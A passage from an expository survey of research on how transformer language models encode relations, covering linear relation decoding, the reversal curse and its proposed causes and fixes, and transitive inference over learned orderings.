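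Both ideas continued in models of knowledge graphs, which are large databases of triples. TransE represents relations as translations, and RotatE represents them as rotations. RESCAL gives each relation a full matrix and scores facts bilinearly. DistMult saves space by allowing nonzero numbers only on the diagonal of each matrix, but a diagonal matrix equals its transpose, so DistMult can't distinguish "Ana is a parent of Ben" from "Ben is a parent of Ana". In all these models, the designer chooses the form and training finds values to fit it. The designers of a language model don't choose a form for relations, so researchers have to find out which form, if any, training produced.

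### Extracting a relation from a language model

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested for linear maps without training a probe. For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", s is the hidden state at the last token of the name in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model computes o from s through a complicated function F, so o = F(s).

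Any smooth function looks linear close to a given point. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Near an example subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀) = J s + (F(s₀) − J s₀)

The researchers averaged J and the constant in brackets over eight subjects to get a matrix W and a constant vector b for the relation. They also multiplied W by a number β greater than 1, because the model's rescaling steps made the estimated changes too small. The result is βWs + b, a linear map plus a translation.

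They then applied this formula to new subjects and counted how often it predicted the same first token as the full model, a measure they called faithfulness. The tests covered 47 relations involving facts, common sense, grammar and social biases, and used only examples that the model answered correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. A pure translation from s to o did worse, as did a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples.

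The researchers also used the map to change the model's answers. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they computed the change in o that would produce "guitar", used an approximate inverse of W to convert it into a change in s, and edited the hidden state. Across relations, the success of such edits correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.84).

A further experiment separated knowledge stored in the model's weights from knowledge given in the prompt. The prompts repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, so that GPT-J would continue with it. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer in only 2% of these prompts. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the top prediction was the true answer in 54%, so the stored fact was often still recoverable while the model was repeating the false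 one.

This evidence supports linear recovery of single facts, but not the use of matrix algebra to invert or chain relations. W maps middle-layer vectors to final-layer vectors, so its output is not the kind of vector it takes as input, and squaring it has no clear meaning. By contrast, *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) looked for relation matrices that act on one shared set of entity vectors, and found bilinear structure in trained transformers.

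### Relations that resist a linear map

GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried was more than 6% faithful for the "company CEO" relation.

The failures were most common where the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that such large sets of answers may not fit a linear code at a single layer.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. A linear map matched the model's answers 87.5% of the time for a country's capital, but only 7.5% of the time for a person's father. They argue that much of the difference comes from the subject's vector and not from the relation. On this account, "France" readily evokes "Paris", while few people's names evoke their fathers. To test this, they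 averaged Jacobians for the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Although this measure contained no information about the relation, it correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations. The correlation was positive in all seven models they tested, though only 0.43 in GPT-J.

The number of possible answers also matters. The map for the gender of a name did better than the neutral prompt predicted, since there were only two possible answers, while the maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs did worse.

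Some scores are also misleading because these tests check only the first token of an answer. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can reproduce that token without identifying any institution. In other cases, the model seems to represent the wrong subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", which suit the rabbi Henry Sobel better.

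Rohweder and colleagues also combined parts of different maps. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they added the constant b from the "capital" map to the term βWs from the "largest city" map. The combination gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the intact "capital" map, while the constant alone gave none. In this case, the matrix seems to bring out information about the country, and the added vector seems to select the relation. Two relations about athletes gave similar results. The maps are linear in form, but the difference between relations may be closer to a translation. Four relations are too few to show that this holds generally.

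### Relation maps as property extractors

The matrices for different relations can be compressed together, which suggests that they share structure. In GPT-J, the matrices for 47 relations contain about 788 million numbers. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) replaces them with a tensor network, a few small shared arrays that multiply together to produce a matrix for whichever relation is given as input. Networks with fewer than a million numbers gave more accurate answers than separately trained low-rank matrices.

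To find out what the matrices share, they applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, using an enlarged set of 79 relations chosen to include some with related meanings. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with an accuracy of about 0.65 in any combination. The occupation map was more accurate on characteristics than the characteristic map was. Maps for unrelated properties mostly scored zero on each other's subjects. Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

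Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country associated with this", rather than specific relations. This weakens the case for logical structure. A map that returns a country for both cities and dishes can be accurate without distinguishing "capital of" from "food of". A family relation would be a harder test, because Ana's parent and Ana's child are both people associated with Ana.

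The tensor networks could also generate matrices for relations withheld from training, but only if the training set included a similar relation. For arithmetic, however, networks trained on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number times 9" produced matrices for unseen operations with an average accuracy of 0.96. Arithmetic relations vary in a regular way, which may be why the networks could generalize to new ones.

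### What a relation's symmetries allow

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) derives which relation matrices training can produce, whereas the studies so far examined finished models. Suppose a vocabulary consists of many married couples, and all of them play the same role in the training data. Swapping one couple with another, or the spouses within a couple, then leaves the data unchanged. The average update to the weights is also unchanged by these swaps, so a matrix that starts out treating the couples alike will continue to do so.

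Write U for the matrix that carries out such a swap. The condition on a weight matrix W is

W U = U W

Once the vectors are centred so that their average is zero, every matrix that satisfies this for every swap is a weighted sum of two matrices. One returns the same person, and the other returns the spouse.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on pairs of tokens, some of which had a fixed partner while others appeared in a new pairing each time. The matrix that returns a token's usual partner, which is parametric knowledge, developed first. It then slowed the development of the circuit that finds partners in the prompt, because the model already answered many questions correctly without it. If a share f of the tokens are rare, and the usual partner is wrong for a share v of the others, the training signal for that circuit falls to a fraction

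f + (1 − f) v

of its original strength. With both shares at 10%, only 19% remains.

For a directed relation such as "parent of", swapping a parent with their own child would change the data, so fewer swaps are allowed and more building blocks remain. If every person belongs to at most one pair, there are five building blocks. The first three map each person to themselves, one for parents, one for children and one for people in no pair. The fourth maps each parent to their child, and the fifth, its transpose, maps each child to their parent.

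The same method applies to families like Ana's. Many interchangeable three-generation families give nine building blocks, one for each ordered pair of positions in the family. One leads from grandparent to grandchild, even if no text ever states who anyone's grandparent is. The symmetries allow a model to store that relation directly, but they don't show that training will give it any weight.

The proof requires fixed, orthonormal embeddings, so it doesn't cover geometric memory, in which embeddings move closer together during training. It also shows only that weights that already have this structure keep it. The evidence that ordinary training leads towards the structure comes from experiments on small models.

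Within those limits, the result implies that a transformer can represent "child of" as the exact transpose of its inverse, "parent of", but the symmetries don't guarantee that it learns both. The parent-to-child matrix and its transpose have separate weights, so training can strengthen one and leave the other at zero.

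## Does a model that has stored a fact also have its inverse?

Training can strengthen the matrix that leads from parents to children without adding its transpose, which leads from children to parents. Language models often behave as if this has happened. After learning "Ana is a parent of Ben", a model may name Ben when asked for Ana's child but do no better than chance when asked for Ben's parent. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model has the curse if it learns "A is B" from its training text but can't answer with A when asked about B.

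"A is B" is only shorthand, since swapping the two terms doesn't always give a true statement. Every whale is a mammal, but not every mammal is a whale. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by a relation and its proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of". If the training sentence is "Ana is a parent of Ben", a question can still differ from it in the relation, in the order of the names, or in both.

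| Question | Answer | Relation | Order of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is a parent of whom? | Ben | Same | Same |
| Who is a child of Ana? | Ben | Inverse | Same |
| Who is a parent of Ben? | Ana | Same | Reversed |
| Ben is a child of whom? | Ana | Inverse | Reversed |

The reversal curse affects the last two questions, which mention Ben and ask for Ana.

### Invented celebrities and real parents

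Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of the facts, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The researchers then tested the largest version of GPT-3 on each fact in both directions.

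| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that answers wrongly may still have stored a weak trace of the reverse fact, so they also compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the training set. Across four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, they found no significant difference. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset or a question-and-answer format. Meta's Llama-1 failed in the same way.

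They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because they didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and its later training may have discouraged it from answering questions about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

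A larger training set doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a fact's inverse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that a few things come up very often in text and most come up rarely. Even an internet-sized training set can therefore contain many facts in only one order, though it may include common facts in both. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) still lists reverse questions and rare facts as cases in which models are likely to fail.

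In some of these failures, the model may have stored the reverse fact but be unable to recall it. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* cites evidence from *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) that models unable to produce the reverse answer can sometimes pick it from a list. But a list that includes Ana's name also lets the model use the forward fact, by checking whether Ana leads to Ben. A correct choice is therefore weak evidence that the weights contain a path from Ben to Ana.

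### Why the update runs one way

The asymmetry comes from what next-token training rewards.

1. The sentence "Ana is a parent of Ben" trains the model to make "Ben" more likely after "Ana is a parent of".
2. Training also rewards the model for predicting "Ana" at the start of the sentence, but "Ben" comes later, and attention can't look ahead.
3. At no point does this sentence reward the model for predicting "Ana" from "Ben".

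In the lookup table from earlier sections, the sentence adds only Ben ⊗ Ana. If the two vectors are at right angles and have length one, the table returns Ben for Ana. For Ben it returns

(Ben ⊗ Ana) Ben = (Ana · Ben) Ben = 0

Every name then has the same score, so the model does no better than chance. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because predicting "Ben" doesn't require Ben's representation to hold information about Ana, even though that information might be useful later.

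*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer trained only on forward facts does not learn their inverses. The transformer has one layer, fixed attention and a separate unit for each person. When given a reverse question, it assigns the correct person the same score as every other person of the right type.

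They also found that the model could learn the reverse link if the training data included statements such as "The name of Ana is Ana", which contain no information about Ben. The explanation depends on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be small when a few patterns can produce the whole matrix. In their setting, gradient descent favours solutions with a small nuclear norm. A simplified version with two people shows the effect. Let the columns stand for the name the model reads and the rows for the name it predicts:

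| | Reads Ana | Reads Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts Ana | a | x |
| Predicts Ben | 1 | a |

The 1 is the stated link from Ana to Ben, x is the reverse link, and a links each name to itself. For a two-by-two matrix, the nuclear norm is

√(sum of the squared entries + 2 |a² − x|)

Without the identity statements, a is 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0. With them, a is 1, and the norm is √5 (about 2.24) when x is 0 but 2 when x is 1, so including the reverse link makes the solution simpler.

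The proof assumes that the vectors for a relation and its inverse point in exactly opposite directions, so its model starts with information that a real model would have to learn.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 randomly paired couples. Forward facts alone gave no correct reverse answers, but adding identity statements raised accuracy to about 50%. The identity statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did, especially when the forward facts appeared six times as often. The second statement doesn't mention Alice's husband, Bob, but it trains the model to answer a question about a wife with "Alice". The model also learned to answer "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife, a shortcut that interfered with the reversal.

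### Reversing a fact in the prompt

When the prompt contains "Ana is a parent of Ben", the model can attend to that sentence and use a general procedure to find the person in the right role. It doesn't need a link from Ben to Ana in its weights. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 could make this kind of inference well.

A model also has to learn how to invert a fact given in its prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers, in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They gave it prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with unfamiliar names in place of the letters, and it completed 6% correctly. After further training on 30,000 small groups of facts that included both a relation and its inverse, it completed 38% correctly, and with 50,000 groups it reached 99%. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*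 (2025) also describes GPT-2-type models as having a reversal curse for facts in the prompt, and attributes it to reliance on surface word order.

The model could also have reached 99% by naming the person who isn't in the question, so the result doesn't prove that it learned an abstract rule for inversion. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may solve some of their prompts by shallow matching.

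### A thousand families

A model doesn't learn a fact's inverse from a single sentence, but if it sees many facts in both directions, it might learn a rule and apply it to facts it has seen in only one direction. Dong-Kyum Kim and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, in which each of three couples had a son and a daughter. Eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister) gave 36 facts per family.

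For 500 families, the training text contained all 36 facts. For the other 500, it left out who everyone's father and mother were, and the researchers tested the model on those missing facts. For example, the model might have seen that Jacob's daughter is Colleen and then have to name Colleen's father. Colleen is also Jamie's daughter, so the model can't just reverse "daughter of". It also has to work out which parent is the father, using a fact such as Jacob being Jamie's husband.

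The researchers trained 27 transformers from scratch, each with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters. They used nine levels of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, and three random starting points for each level. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but those with a weight decay below 1.0 did poorly on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some models answered almost every question correctly, but others still failed.

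Each family has three fathers, so a model that used only the family name and the word "father" would be right a third of the time. Kim and colleagues chose two models to examine more closely, one with an accuracy below 40% and the other above 98%.

They fitted three probes (a bilinear score, a linear map and a translation) to each layer of both models, using 125 families for which the training text had included all the facts. They then tested the probes on another 125 such families, where a probe that ignored the subject would again be right a third of the time. In the successful model, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose above 95% in the middle layers (6 to 9), while the other two stayed near or below one third. The translation worked only for husbands and wives. None of the three probes found a consistent structure in the failed model.

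In the successful model's middle layers, the bilinear matrices also followed the relations' algebra. The transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives, and the product of the "husband" and "mother" matrices identified fathers. The same operations had low accuracy in the failed model.

The transpose tests covered spouses and siblings, but not parents and children, the relation that matters most for the missing facts. The sibling test also worked partly because every child in these families had exactly one sibling, of the other sex, which made "brother" and "sister" exact inverses. In a family with two sisters, reversing "sister" doesn't lead to a brother.

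### What happened when the researchers changed a husband

If a model uses a shared representation for a relation and its inverse, changing one should be able to change the other. To test this, Kim and colleagues made 50 separate edits in each model, each giving a woman a new husband. They adjusted only the output weights of one feed-forward layer at a time and trained on only the new fact. They checked whether the new husband's wife had changed, whether the woman's children now had him as their father, and whether he now had them as his son and daughter.

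Both the successful and the failed models learned the new fact almost perfectly. In successful models, the change usually spread to the related facts, while in failed models it almost never did. The successful models also preserved unrelated facts better. A model's highest accuracy on the bilinear probe strongly predicted how far its edits spread, with an R² of 0.939. But the models tended either to succeed or to fail, so much of this correlation could come from the difference between the two groups.

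Edits to layers 1 to 4 spread best, even though the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. The researchers suggest that an edit has to reach the early layers where the model builds its representation of a person, so that later layers can use the updated version.

The expected changes follow only in the artificial world of the training data, where every mother's husband is also her children's father. A real woman can remarry without changing who her children's father is. The experiment therefore shows that a change can spread according to patterns in the training data, but not that the model can tell which consequences are logically necessary.

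The broader finding also has limits. Half of the families showed the relations in both directions, so the training data had many examples pairing each relation with its inverse. Kim and colleagues put all the facts about a family in the same training document and repeated it with its sentences in 1,000 different orders, so a parent's name could appear before or after a child's, even when the text never said who the parent was. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, each document contained only a short statement about one person. Some of Kim and colleagues' models also failed despite strong weight decay, and most of the internal evidence comes from comparing two selected models. Kim and colleagues didn't alter the fitted matrices to see whether the model's answers changed, so the probes don't establish that the model uses those matrices.

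### One fact or two entries

Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined two such methods in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Masked language modelling hides some words and trains a model to fill them in using the words on both sides. The other method keeps next-token prediction but puts a partly hidden copy of each sentence before the full one. If the partly hidden copy hides "Ana" but shows "Ben", the model can use "Ben" to predict "Ana" in the full one.

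The models were trained on many facts in both directions, then tested on others they had seen in only one. With ordinary next-token training, they scored near 0%. The other training methods did much better, but only if they sometimes hid the name that the reverse question would ask for.

| Task | Masked language modelling | Next-token training with a partly hidden copy | Either method without hiding that name |
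|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column suggests that these methods work by supplying the missing training signal, from Ben to Ana. They could do this without creating a single representation that works in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activity inside the feed-forward layers when the models answered forward and reverse questions. Even in successful models, the activity for the two directions of a fact remained far apart.

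They also tested whether reversing a fact changed the activity in a recognisable way. For each fact, they subtracted the activity for the reverse question from that for the forward question, and did the same for pairs of facts that weren't reversals. They then used a linear classifier to try to tell the two kinds of difference apart. With the partly hidden copies, it couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same person. The researchers interpret these results as evidence that the two directions of a fact are stored as separate entries.

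They note that a non-linear operation could still connect the two. Their classifier could also miss some linear operations, because it looks for a direction that all reversals share. For example, in the code for whole facts built from the three-number patterns for Ana, Ben and Cleo, inversion swaps the subject's pattern with the object's. The difference in the subject's place is Ana − Ben = (1, 0, −1) for one parent fact and Ben − Cleo = (−1, 1, 0) for the other. The same linear operation reverses both facts, although it changes them in different directions. The large distances in the experiment are evidence against a shared representation, but they don't rule out a regular link of this kind.

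### When Ana is more than one token

Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that the main difficulty is in how transformers represent people, not in the one-way order of training. They first gave each person a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. They trained transformers on many facts in both directions and others in only one, then tested whether the models could reverse the one-way facts. The models usually ranked the correct person near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) between 0.81 and 0.975.

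When each person had a two-token name, like a first name and surname, the accuracy of standard transformers fell to 0.0%. Making the models deeper or using the same token vectors for input and output didn't help.

The model with single vectors may do better because its training compares each prediction with the vectors of all the people. Learning that Ana leads to Ben can therefore move Ben's vector towards the hidden state the model computed from Ana. If the model also uses that vector when it reads about Ben, some information about Ana is available in the reverse direction. With a two-token name, the model builds one representation of Ben as it reads his name and another as it predicts that name, and the two need not match. Wang and Sun call this mismatch "inconsistency". It is a failure to bind the two representations of the same person.

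Their second explanation is that learning about one person can interfere with what the model stores about another. Suppose a and b are the model's vectors for two people, and α and β are the feed-forward activations that produce them. If L is the training loss and η the step size, one update changes a by

Δa = −η (α · α) ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change in a that training requires. The second comes from the other person and is zero only if the two sets of activations don't overlap. People with similar names are likely to have overlapping activations, so an update meant for one can distort what the model stores about the other.

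To address the first problem, Wang and Sun trained models to predict a person's internal representation instead of the tokens in their name. This made reversal possible, but performance fell as the models became deeper or more people shared a first name or surname. Adding a memory layer that kept different people's representations separate improved performance considerably. The memory layer didn't help standard transformers, which suggests inconsistency is the first obstacle.

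Results from Ma and colleagues fit this account. With their identity statements, reversal accuracy was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token names, and 10% for three-token names. Wang and Sun's solutions require that the researchers know where the model represents a person and that each name belongs to only one person. They therefore don't yet show how a general language model could learn to do this by itself.

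### Missing meaning or reversed order

A model could fail to name Ben's parent because it hasn't learned that "parent" and "child" are inverses, or because it can't recall the first name in a fact when given the second. Zhu and colleagues separated these possibilities experimentally. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on small groups of facts about family members, friends and jobs. Many of the groups stated relations in both directions, but the ones used for testing stated them in only one.

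After training on "A is the father of B", the models answered "Who is the son of A?" with more than 95% accuracy under suitable conditions. This question uses the inverse relation but keeps the names in the same order, like the second row of the table at the start of this section. The models did far worse when the question named B and the answer was A. Accuracy peaked at around 50% for "Who is the father of B?", even though that question doesn't require an inverse relation.

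The same gap appeared for friendship, although friendship is symmetric and has no separate inverse to learn. The gap almost disappeared for facts about jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned what the relations meant, and that left-to-right training caused the failures.

They also trained a diffusion language model, which can fill in hidden tokens without working from left to right, and found almost no difference between the two orders. However, they call the model's training immature and draw only a qualitative conclusion from it. *DiffER* (2026) found reversal failures in diffusion models too. One model answered "Who is A's parent?" almost perfectly but did much worse on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same person from the same starting point. The paper attributes the failures to both a weak grasp of how the relations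 correspond and a tendency to break up multi-token names. A model therefore needs to learn the inverse relation as well as a path back to the first name. Zhu and colleagues' models had received thousands of examples of the inverse relation.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Order alone doesn't easily explain the results of Wang and Sun's models with single vectors, which reversed facts they had learned in only one direction, without a new training objective. But Wang and Sun's account doesn't explain why some of Kim and colleagues' models succeeded. Those were standard transformers, and the people they learned about had names of several words, many of them shared with other people.

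The two studies differed in several ways. Kim and colleagues used strong weight decay, put all the facts about a family in one document, and gave the models other relatives from which to work out the answer. Ma and colleagues suggest that weight decay might matter because it favours the kind of low-nuclear-norm solution that includes the reverse link in their proof. In their fine-tuning experiment, accuracy rose from 12% to 55% when weight decay increased from 0.15 to 0.30, but fell to 33% at 0.45.

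A useful experiment would put only one fact in each document and vary both weight decay and the number of tokens in a name. If strong weight decay helped models learn the inverse for names of any length, binding would look less important. If it worked only for one-token names, that would favour Wang and Sun's account. If it didn't work at all, the shared family documents or the additional relations would more likely explain Kim and colleagues' success.

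Editing could test whether a repaired model has one shared representation or two separate entries. Researchers could take a model that was trained with hidden words and correctly answers questions about Ana and Ben in both directions, then teach it only that Ana is now a parent of Dara instead. If it then named Ana as Dara's parent, the two directions would be connected somehow, even if no linear probe could find the connection. If it could name Dara as Ana's child but not Ana as Dara's parent, that would support Coda-Forno and colleagues' view that the model learned the two directions separately.

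## Do orderings and category hierarchies keep their logic?

Unlike reversing a fact, transitivity can give a fact about two people whom the text never mentioned together. If Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cleo, then Ana is older than Cleo. Psychologists call this transitive inference and test it in children and animals by teaching an order one neighbouring pair at a time, then asking about pairs that are further apart. Seven items form 21 pairs, so a learner who has seen only the six neighbouring pairs has to infer the other 15.

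### One number per person

A model can pass this test by giving each person a single number, a rank s, and answering that i is older than j whenever sᵢ − sⱼ is positive. Suppose training has made the difference positive for Ana and Ben and for Ben and Cleo. Then

s(Ana) − s(Cleo) = [s(Ana) − s(Ben)] + [s(Ben) − s(Cleo)]

is a sum of two positive numbers, so it must be positive too. The same holds for a chain of any length, and the model needs no intermediate steps. Swapping the two people changes the sign, so the ranks also give the inverse relation, "younger than".

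A lookup table fits the neighbouring pairs equally well but stores no information about the pair Ana and Cleo except crosstalk, so only tests on distant pairs can show which solution a model has learned.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, ran this test on one-layer transformers with hidden orders of 10, 15 and 20 items. The models learned the neighbouring pairs almost immediately and the distant pairs only later. As the models learned the distant pairs, the items' embeddings collapsed towards a line. With 15 items, position along the line correlated at 0.96 with true rank.

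Singh explains the line by weight decay. Let w be the direction from which the model reads ranks, with length one. Each embedding then splits into a part along w and a part r at right angles to it:

hᵢ = sᵢ w + rᵢ, so |hᵢ|² = sᵢ² + |rᵢ|²

The comparisons depend only on s. Weight decay penalises the total length, so the penalty is smallest when every r is zero, which puts all the items on one line. If neighbours must differ by at least 1, the ranks that minimise the penalty for three people are −1, 0 and 1. Models trained without weight decay never formed a line.

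The proof predicts equal gaps, but the trained models had wider gaps at the ends. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour, but the proof already accounts for that. A likelier reason is that ordinary training keeps rewarding gaps wider than the minimum, and widening an end gap pushes only one item outwards, while widening a middle gap pushes many.

People and animals usually do better on distant pairs than on close ones, a pattern known as the symbolic distance effect. Singh's models showed the same effect in their confidence, which rose with distance even when all their answers were correct. Step-by-step chaining would produce the opposite pattern, because a longer chain has more steps that can go wrong.

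With further training, however, both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated, and Singh analysed each model at its peak. Singh also looked for lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba. Rank correlated with one of the main axes at about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months. The directions for digits, months and size adjectives were nearly perpendicular, so the model doesn't seem to have one general direction for "more than".

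### Orders learned in training and orders read in a prompt

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of knowledge by training small transformers to order seven images. In one condition the order never changed, so the models could store it in their weights. These models were trained only on neighbouring pairs, but they scored above chance on pairs at every distance in the order and did better on pairs further apart.

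In the other condition, each example had new images in a new order, and the prompt listed every neighbouring pair with its answer. These models learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. On unlisted pairs from the middle of the order, they did no better than chance. They beat chance when a question included the first or last item, but this doesn't require combining facts, because the first item wins every comparison in the prompt and the last item loses every one.

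The models learned to infer the order from the prompt when the training questions included distant pairs. They also did so after Geerts and colleagues first trained them on linear regression, where they had to work out a linear function from examples in the prompt. The researchers think this earlier training encouraged the models to assign each item a number.

Models handled orders better when the orders were stored in their weights than when they were given in the prompt, as with the path-star graphs. This is possibly because many comparisons during training adjust the same embedding for each item, whereas a prompt has to supply the whole order at once. Inverses showed the opposite pattern, since models often invert a fact in the prompt but fail to invert one stored in their weights.

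### Comparing ranks and following steps

A model can also follow the prompt's statements one at a time, from Ana to Ben and then from Ben to Cleo. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, call this algebraic inference and the comparison of stored ranks geometric inference. They predicted that greater distance between two items in the ordering would help geometric inference and hurt algebraic inference.

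Forty people learned one order of seven items. They then answered questions about those items from memory, and about new items while the screen showed how neighbouring items were related. People were more accurate when the items were farther apart in the learned order, but less accurate and slower when they were farther apart in the new one. Response times did not increase with distance for the learned order.

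Researchers gave language models familiar orders, such as countries by population, and invented ones, such as people by height. Of 18 models, 15 did better on familiar orders when the items were farther apart in the order, but worse on invented ones. When models could write out their reasoning, 18 of 19 needed more reasoning for invented orders than for familiar ones, and more still as the distance grew.

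The two strategies can also conflict. If a prompt reverses a real order, for example by stating that trucks are larger than windmills, the stored ranks favour the wrong answer. Russin and colleagues tested 110 combinations of a model and a real-world order. In 81 combinations, models that answered immediately were more accurate on prompts that matched the real order than on prompts that reversed it. In 98, accuracy on the reversed prompts improved with more written reasoning.

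Interventions separated the mechanism for recalling a stored ranking from the one for reasoning from a prompt. In Qwen3-32B, the researchers erased the direction that encoded a familiar ranking of US states by population. Accuracy fell on questions that relied on stored knowledge, but the model could still reason correctly from a prompt. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the relevant statements in the prompt had roughly the opposite effect. The small transformers gave the same result. These experiments are causal evidence that some models use a rank direction, while Singh's evidence was only correlational.

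The training data affected which strategy the small transformers learned. When a few orders dominated the data, the models stored those orders and were poor at using new ones given in a prompt. When 100 conflicting orders of the same items were about equally common, the models relied on the prompt. Over a fairly wide range between these extremes, they could do both.

The algebraic strategy depended on written steps, so it doesn't show that a model can chain facts within one pass. Long written reasoning can also hurt performance. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to judge statements in propositional logic, either immediately or after writing a proof. Writing proofs helped on varied problems with fairly short proofs, but on narrow sets of problems with long proofs, the models that answered immediately did better by as much as 50 percentage points. A simpler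 task based on transitive inference showed a similar trade-off.

### Friends and cousins on a line

Numerical ranks are always transitive, even when the relation they represent is not. Suppose a model learns that Ana is a friend of Ben and that Ben is a friend of Cleo, and it gives Ana the highest rank and Cleo the lowest. From these ranks, it will predict that Ana is a friend of Cleo, which doesn't follow, and that Ben is not a friend of Ana. If the training text states both friendships in both directions, no ranks can fit it, because Ana would have to rank both above and below Ben.

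The model could instead treat two people as friends if their positions on the line differ by less than 1.5. With Ana at 0, Ben at 1 and Cleo at 2, this correctly makes Ben friends with both Ana and Cleo without making them friends with each other. But the rule fails if Ben has three friends who are not friends with one another. All three must be less than 1.5 from Ben, so the outermost two must be less than 3 apart. Since the three must also be at least 1.5 from one another, the outermost two must be at least 3 apart, which is a contradiction. Representing friendship therefore requires more dimensions or a different kind of code.

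Singh's small models and those of Geerts and colleagues learned orders that were transitive. Their success on distant pairs doesn't show that they learned the relation was transitive, because a general tendency to arrange items on a line would give the same results. Geerts and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring pairs alone don't determine the answers for distant pairs. They also found that language models made more transitive inferences when the prompt encouraged them to picture a line than when it suggested a circle. A more informative experiment would teach one model both "is older than" and "is a friend of" for the same people, and check whether it extended only the first to distant pairs.

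The months form a cycle, since January follows December, and they fitted a line less well than the digits or size adjectives did. This suggests that Qwen's embeddings don't arrange every sequence in a line. But the test covered only three sets of words and included no interventions, so it is weak evidence about how the model reasons.

A line also fails when some items have no order between them. Ana is an ancestor of Ben, and Fay is an ancestor of Gus, but the two families are unrelated. On a single line, anyone with a higher rank would count as an ancestor of everyone below. Tong and colleagues used separate branches like these in their transitive task. Two numbers per person are enough to represent this example, if a person counts as an ancestor only when both numbers are higher:

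| Person | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 |
| Fay | 2 | 4 |
| Gus | 1 | 3 |

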